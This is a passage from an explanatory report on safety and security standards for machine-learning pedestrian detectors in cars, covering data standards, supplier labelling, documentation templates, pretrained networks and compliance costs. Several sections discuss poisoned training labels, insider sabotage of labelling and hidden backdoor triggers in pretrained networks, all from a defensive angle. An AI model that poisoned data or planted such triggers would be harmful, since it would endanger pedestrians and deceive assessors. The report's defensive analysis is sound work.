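Separate security standards are also easier to reuse. ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard for information security management, applies to any kind of organisation. EASA says that Part-IS is mostly consistent with it, so a company that already follows ISO/IEC 27001 can analyse what is missing and extend its existing system. It must also add aviation safety to the risks it considers. A security standard written only for machine learning would make the company build a second system.

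The strongest reason to leave detailed security requirements out of ED-324 is probably that security changes faster than data management. The ways to check whether a dataset covers fog change slowly, whereas a new poisoning method can make last year's defence useless. ED-324 has taken seven years so far, so some of those requirements would be out of date before publication, and each correction could reopen the whole document to another thousand comments.

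The case for joining data and security requirements is that someone can change approved labels between the data review and the training run. The company can then show the data assessor an approved dataset and the security assessor a well-protected car. Both assessments can be correct within their scope even though the car's detector was trained on poisoned data.

Data and security requirements can also conflict. If a security team deletes suspicious images after the data team has counted its examples, the data report still shows enough examples of every condition, even if some rare conditions are now missing. An assessor who sees only the data team's file or only the security team's has no reason to notice the problem.

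Covering data and security in one document doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on them together, though. One subject can easily get only a short chapter, as security seems to have done in TS 22440. A joint standard also can't be published until both parts are ready. If ED-324 had waited for its security subgroup, aviation would have waited even longer for objectives on data.

A better solution is to keep two standards and write the connection into both. The data standard would require evidence that nobody has changed a dataset since the review, and a threat analysis that covers labelling and training. The security standard would list datasets, labels and model files among the things to protect, and require the security team to report every image it removes. These requirements don't depend on a particular attack or defence, so they wouldn't need frequent revision. SAE International and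 EUROCAE already plan a second issue of ED-324 to cover more kinds of machine learning, and the requirements would fit there.

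## Suppliers, skills and cost

Companies rarely build a pedestrian detector alone. A carmaker may buy recordings from one firm, labels from another and a partly trained network from a third, so much of the evidence that data and security standards require has to come from suppliers. Meeting the standards also takes money and people who understand machine learning, safety and security. Most of the evidence on these difficulties comes from interviews and small surveys.

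### Labelling in the car industry

*Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) and *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) both report results from seven group interviews held between December 2021 and April 2022 with 19 people from five companies, including three carmakers. Carmakers struggled to tell suppliers what data and labels they needed, partly because there was no agreed way to measure label quality.

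Newer interviews suggest that this has not changed much. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. Gaps in the coverage of rare cases came up in 16 of the interviews. Annotators didn't know, for example, whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Some teams could label only a fifth of the data they had collected. At one company, version conflicts destroyed 15% of the labels for 3D data.

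One quality expert reported that manual checks fell from 10% of the labels to 5% under time pressure. Suppose an annotator has mislabelled all 20 images of people on scooters in a batch. A random 10% check has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of those images, while a 5% check has a 64% chance.

*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), apparently based on the same interviews, describes how requirements get lost on the way to annotators. One participant said that carmakers' instructions may be incomplete or altered by the time they arrive. Another complained about 140-page guidelines. A third had used a list of object types from the US that didn't include trams.

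The paper sorts such problems into 18 types of error, and four industry experts who reviewed the list found it useful. One compared it to the catalogue of failures in an FMEA. But the researchers dropped every problem that came up three times or fewer, so the list covers common errors and could be missing a rare but deadly one.

Documents also go out of date after a system is released. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 practitioners and three researchers in 2025. It describes companies that retrain models and change sensors faster than they update the requirements, security measures and safety evidence, so the written requirements no longer match the detector in use.

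All three recent papers have the same lead author, mostly cover European companies, and rely on what people remember and choose to share. They are good evidence that these problems exist, but they can't show how common those problems are.

### What documentation templates leave out

Many teams describe their models and datasets with standard templates, the best known being Model Cards (2019) and Datasheets for Datasets (2021). Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed the literature on both and found that neither has a section on security. A Model Card has nine sections, including intended use, training data and test results. Security might come up under ethical considerations, but no part of the template addresses it directly. A datasheet includes questions about where the data came from and who may use them, but none about whether anyone has attacked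 the data.

Appel proposes a tenth section for Model Cards, which would cover:

- how attractive and exposed the model is as a target
- where the training and test data came from, and whether anyone screened them for manipulation
- protections applied to the model itself
- protections against theft of the model or its training data
- security tests and their results.

The four additional questions proposed for datasheets, including one about known attacks on the dataset, would help a buyer. But they don't cover a hash of the data or a record of who could change the labels. A carmaker would have to add both to the datasheet to check that its annotation contractor's files were still the ones that reviewers accepted.

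Nobody has tested the proposal. Appel suggests an experiment in which a company requires some of its employees to use the expanded templates, and testers then attack systems documented with and without the templates. The company should choose which teams use them at random, because teams that volunteer for more documentation are probably more careful anyway.

Suppliers may not fill in a longer template. Appel cites a study in which fewer than half of the models had a Model Card, and fewer than a fifth of the cards had a completed section on risks and limitations. Publishing security details can also help attackers, so a supplier may prefer to show them only to customers.

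### Buying data and labels

One participant in the labelling interviews said that no universal benchmark exists for comparing annotation companies. A buyer therefore has to run its own acceptance test. It should get the original recordings, the labelling instructions and hashes that the supplier computed before delivery. Its own experts can then search random images for pedestrians without seeing the supplier's labels. If they find 299 pedestrians and the supplier labelled all of them, the buyer can be 95% confident that the supplier missed fewer than 1%. The buyer also has to check whether the purchased images overlap with its verification data, since a supplier may sell the same recordings to several customers.

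Data poisoning can come from a supplier's own staff. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), and two described poisoning. In one case, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. Yet the most common reason practitioners gave for dismissing poisoning as irrelevant, cited 14 times, was that outsiders couldn't access the data.

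Training data that third parties cannot access may still come partly from public sources. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) reports a survey of 271 practitioners. Among those who said that third parties could not access their training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources.

A company may also be unable to assure clients that its AI systems are secure if its own vendors give it no such assurance. A participant in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), an interview study, described this problem.

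### When nobody will disclose the training data

Developers often start from a pretrained network. In the 2023 survey, 48% of practitioners adapted pretrained third-party models, and only 24% used no third-party models. Fewer than a tenth of respondents worked for carmakers or their suppliers, so the figures for that industry may differ. The National Academies consider it virtually impossible so far to trace an output of the largest pretrained models back to its causes, because the models and their training data are so large.

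Existing standards cover bought-in software, but most were written before learned components were common. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, the company can show that the supplier followed the standard, that the software has a record of reliable use, or that a later assessment makes up for missing evidence. The first route fails if the supplier won't say how it trained the network. The second is little better, because the adapted network is a new one with no record of its own. The third remains, but the assessor has no training data to examine.

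The medical software standard IEC 62304 calls such parts "software of unknown provenance". It requires the manufacturer to specify what it needs the part to do and to review published lists of the part's faults. Pretrained networks rarely come with such a list, and the list wouldn't include a hidden trigger.

ETSI's security standard requires a company that uses a poorly documented model to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add protections. The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with component suppliers, but it exempts most free and open-source components, which developers can download without contacting the supplier.

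So a company may often use such a network if it can defend the decision. It has five main options:

| Option | Main cost | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Demand evidence by contract | Supplier's fees, an auditor, time to negotiate | Whether the supplier knows everything about its own data |
| Train a network from scratch | More images, labels and computing time | Errors and poisoned images in the company's own data |
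| Restrict the component's role | Fewer functions, or a smaller operational design domain | Harm that the component can still do in that role |
| Add independent checks | Sensors and computing power in every product | Failures that the checks share with the component |
| Refuse the network | Delay, and possibly lower accuracy | Whether the replacement is any better |

A contract works only if there is a supplier that values the customer's business enough to accept its terms. A supplier that won't hand over its images may still let an independent auditor inspect them on its premises. A promise of compensation is much less useful than such an inspection, because it pays for an accident without making one less likely.

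Training from scratch is more practical than many developers assume. In 2019, Kaiming He and colleagues at Facebook compared object detectors that started from a pretrained network with detectors trained only on the target images. With 10,000 images, the two were about equally accurate, although training from scratch took longer. With 1,000 images, the detector trained from scratch scored about a third as high. Newer pretrained networks may have a larger advantage. But a carmaker that can collect 71,760 encounters with pedestrians just for testing can probably collect enough images to train its own network.

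Restricting the network's role limits the damage but may move it elsewhere. If the radar can brake without the camera and the network may only add braking, a hidden trigger can't stop the car from braking for a pedestrian the radar has recognised, but it can still make the car brake when nothing is there. If the company uses the network only to draft labels, a backdoor can't act in the car directly, but the network's mistakes can enter the training data.

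The total cost of independent checks rises with the number of products sold. As an illustration, a €30 sensor would add €15 million to the cost of 500,000 cars, which could pay for a lot of data labelling. A second detector adapted from the same pretrained network adds little because it isn't truly independent.

The best option therefore depends on the product. For a detector that triggers full braking in half a million cars, training from scratch looks like the best first choice. A small company that makes warehouse robots and has 1,000 images would do better to keep the pretrained network and use a conventional light barrier to stop the robot. In both cases, the company should decide during the threat analysis, because rejecting a network costs much less before the team has built on it.

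### Machine learning, safety and security teams

These decisions need both machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, two groups that interact very little, according to the National Academies. Machine-learning researchers usually assume that the data has already been collected, whereas safety engineers first specify what data they need. Machine-learning researchers also tend to judge a component by its accuracy alone, and generally don't use the formal specifications and failure analyses that safety engineers rely on.

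This leads to different ideas of progress. A machine-learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that it is acceptable for a new model to get worse at something if it makes a more important improvement elsewhere. That rule is sensible for a photo app but not for a car, where a new detector could miss children whom the old one detected.

The National Academies recommend graduate courses that combine machine learning, system safety, security and cooperation between people and machines. They also recommend more training for the officials who write and enforce the rules. Their description of the skills gap is based on an expert committee's judgement rather than measurement, but surveys support the part about security.

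In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of practitioners reported knowledge of machine learning, 35% of security and 29% of attacks on machine learning. Only 17% reported all three. The real shares may well be lower, because the researchers recruited partly in an online community for a security toolkit, and some people declined to take part because they felt they knew too little. Covering a whole stage gate also requires knowledge of functional safety, which the survey didn't ask about, so probably very few people could do it alone.

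*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals, too few to settle much. Those with an education in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017). Concern was not significantly linked to an education in machine learning (p = 0.10), but a study this small can easily miss a real effect.

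Nearly half of the businesses surveyed for the *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* had no security practices specific to AI (IFF Research, 2025). DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, commissioned the phone survey of 350 businesses, which took place in early 2024. About a third of the 350 were only planning to use AI, and most were not building safety-critical systems, so makers of cars and medical devices may be doing better.

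Companies can't wait for universities to train a new generation. Saeeda and colleagues report that practitioners recommend writing labelling requirements together with annotators, data scientists, legal staff and domain experts. A team could add a security engineer to that group and have annotators test the instructions on a small batch before anyone approves them. This takes a few days and would probably have revealed the missing trams.

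### What compliance costs

The available figures on cost are indirect. Saeeda and Abraham give none, and call for long-term studies to estimate what outdated requirements cost.

Before the EU AI Act became law, a 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch to meet its requirements would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. Makers of cars and medical devices usually have such a system already and would only need to extend it. The estimate excludes the recordings and labels that a safety-critical detector needs, which could easily cost more than the system itself.

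A data scientist at a car supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that fixing labelling errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as proper labelling would have. A research engineer said that saving days on annotation had led to months of debugging. Both are personal estimates, and neither person describes how they reached theirs.

### Paperwork, small companies and late rework

Critics say embedded standards produce paperwork and favour large companies. The second objection is plausible because much of the cost is fixed. A quality management system that costs €260,000 works out at €520 per product for a company that sells 500, but about 50 cents for one that sells 500,000. Large companies can also demand evidence from suppliers that would ignore a small customer.

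The survey evidence is less clear. Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between a company's size and the number of protections it had. Companies that had used machine learning in production for longer had more protections, as did those that had experienced or expected attacks. But the survey counted protections such as documentation and incident response without measuring their quality, so large companies' protections might still have been much better.

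The complaint about paperwork also has some support. The National Research Council warned about documents that hardly anyone reads, and Appel identifies the effort involved as an important reason why practitioners don't use documentation templates.

Supporters of embedded standards reply that late rework costs more than early checks. An often-cited 2004 NASA study estimated that fixing a requirements error once a system is in operation costs 29 to more than 1,500 times as much as fixing it at the start. However, in 2016 Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects and found no consistent evidence that issues took longer to resolve when teams dealt with them later.

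The type of error probably determines which result applies to a learned component. Correcting a script takes little work at any time, much as in ordinary software. A condition missing from the data requirements is more like a hardware fault, because the team can't fix it without new recordings.

Careful labelling is not necessarily cheaper, even when correcting a label later costs three times as much. Suppose careful labelling costs €1 per image, hasty labelling costs €0.70, and each correction costs €3. Hasty labelling then saves money as long as fewer than 10% of the labels need correcting. But this calculation leaves out errors that nobody finds, which add nothing to the labelling bill but could lead to a pedestrian's death. Safety is therefore a better argument for early checks than savings, and companies shouldn't count on the checks to pay for themselves.

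Building the standards into development is hardest to justify for small companies that have to create every process from nothing. Automated checks, such as comparing hashes and counting examples per condition, are the easiest part to justify, so a small company could start with those and reserve meetings and written arguments for the gates before training and independent testing. It should also record how many hours each check takes and how many hours of rework result from errors the check missed. After a few releases, it would have better figures on the cost of compliance than any of these studies provide.
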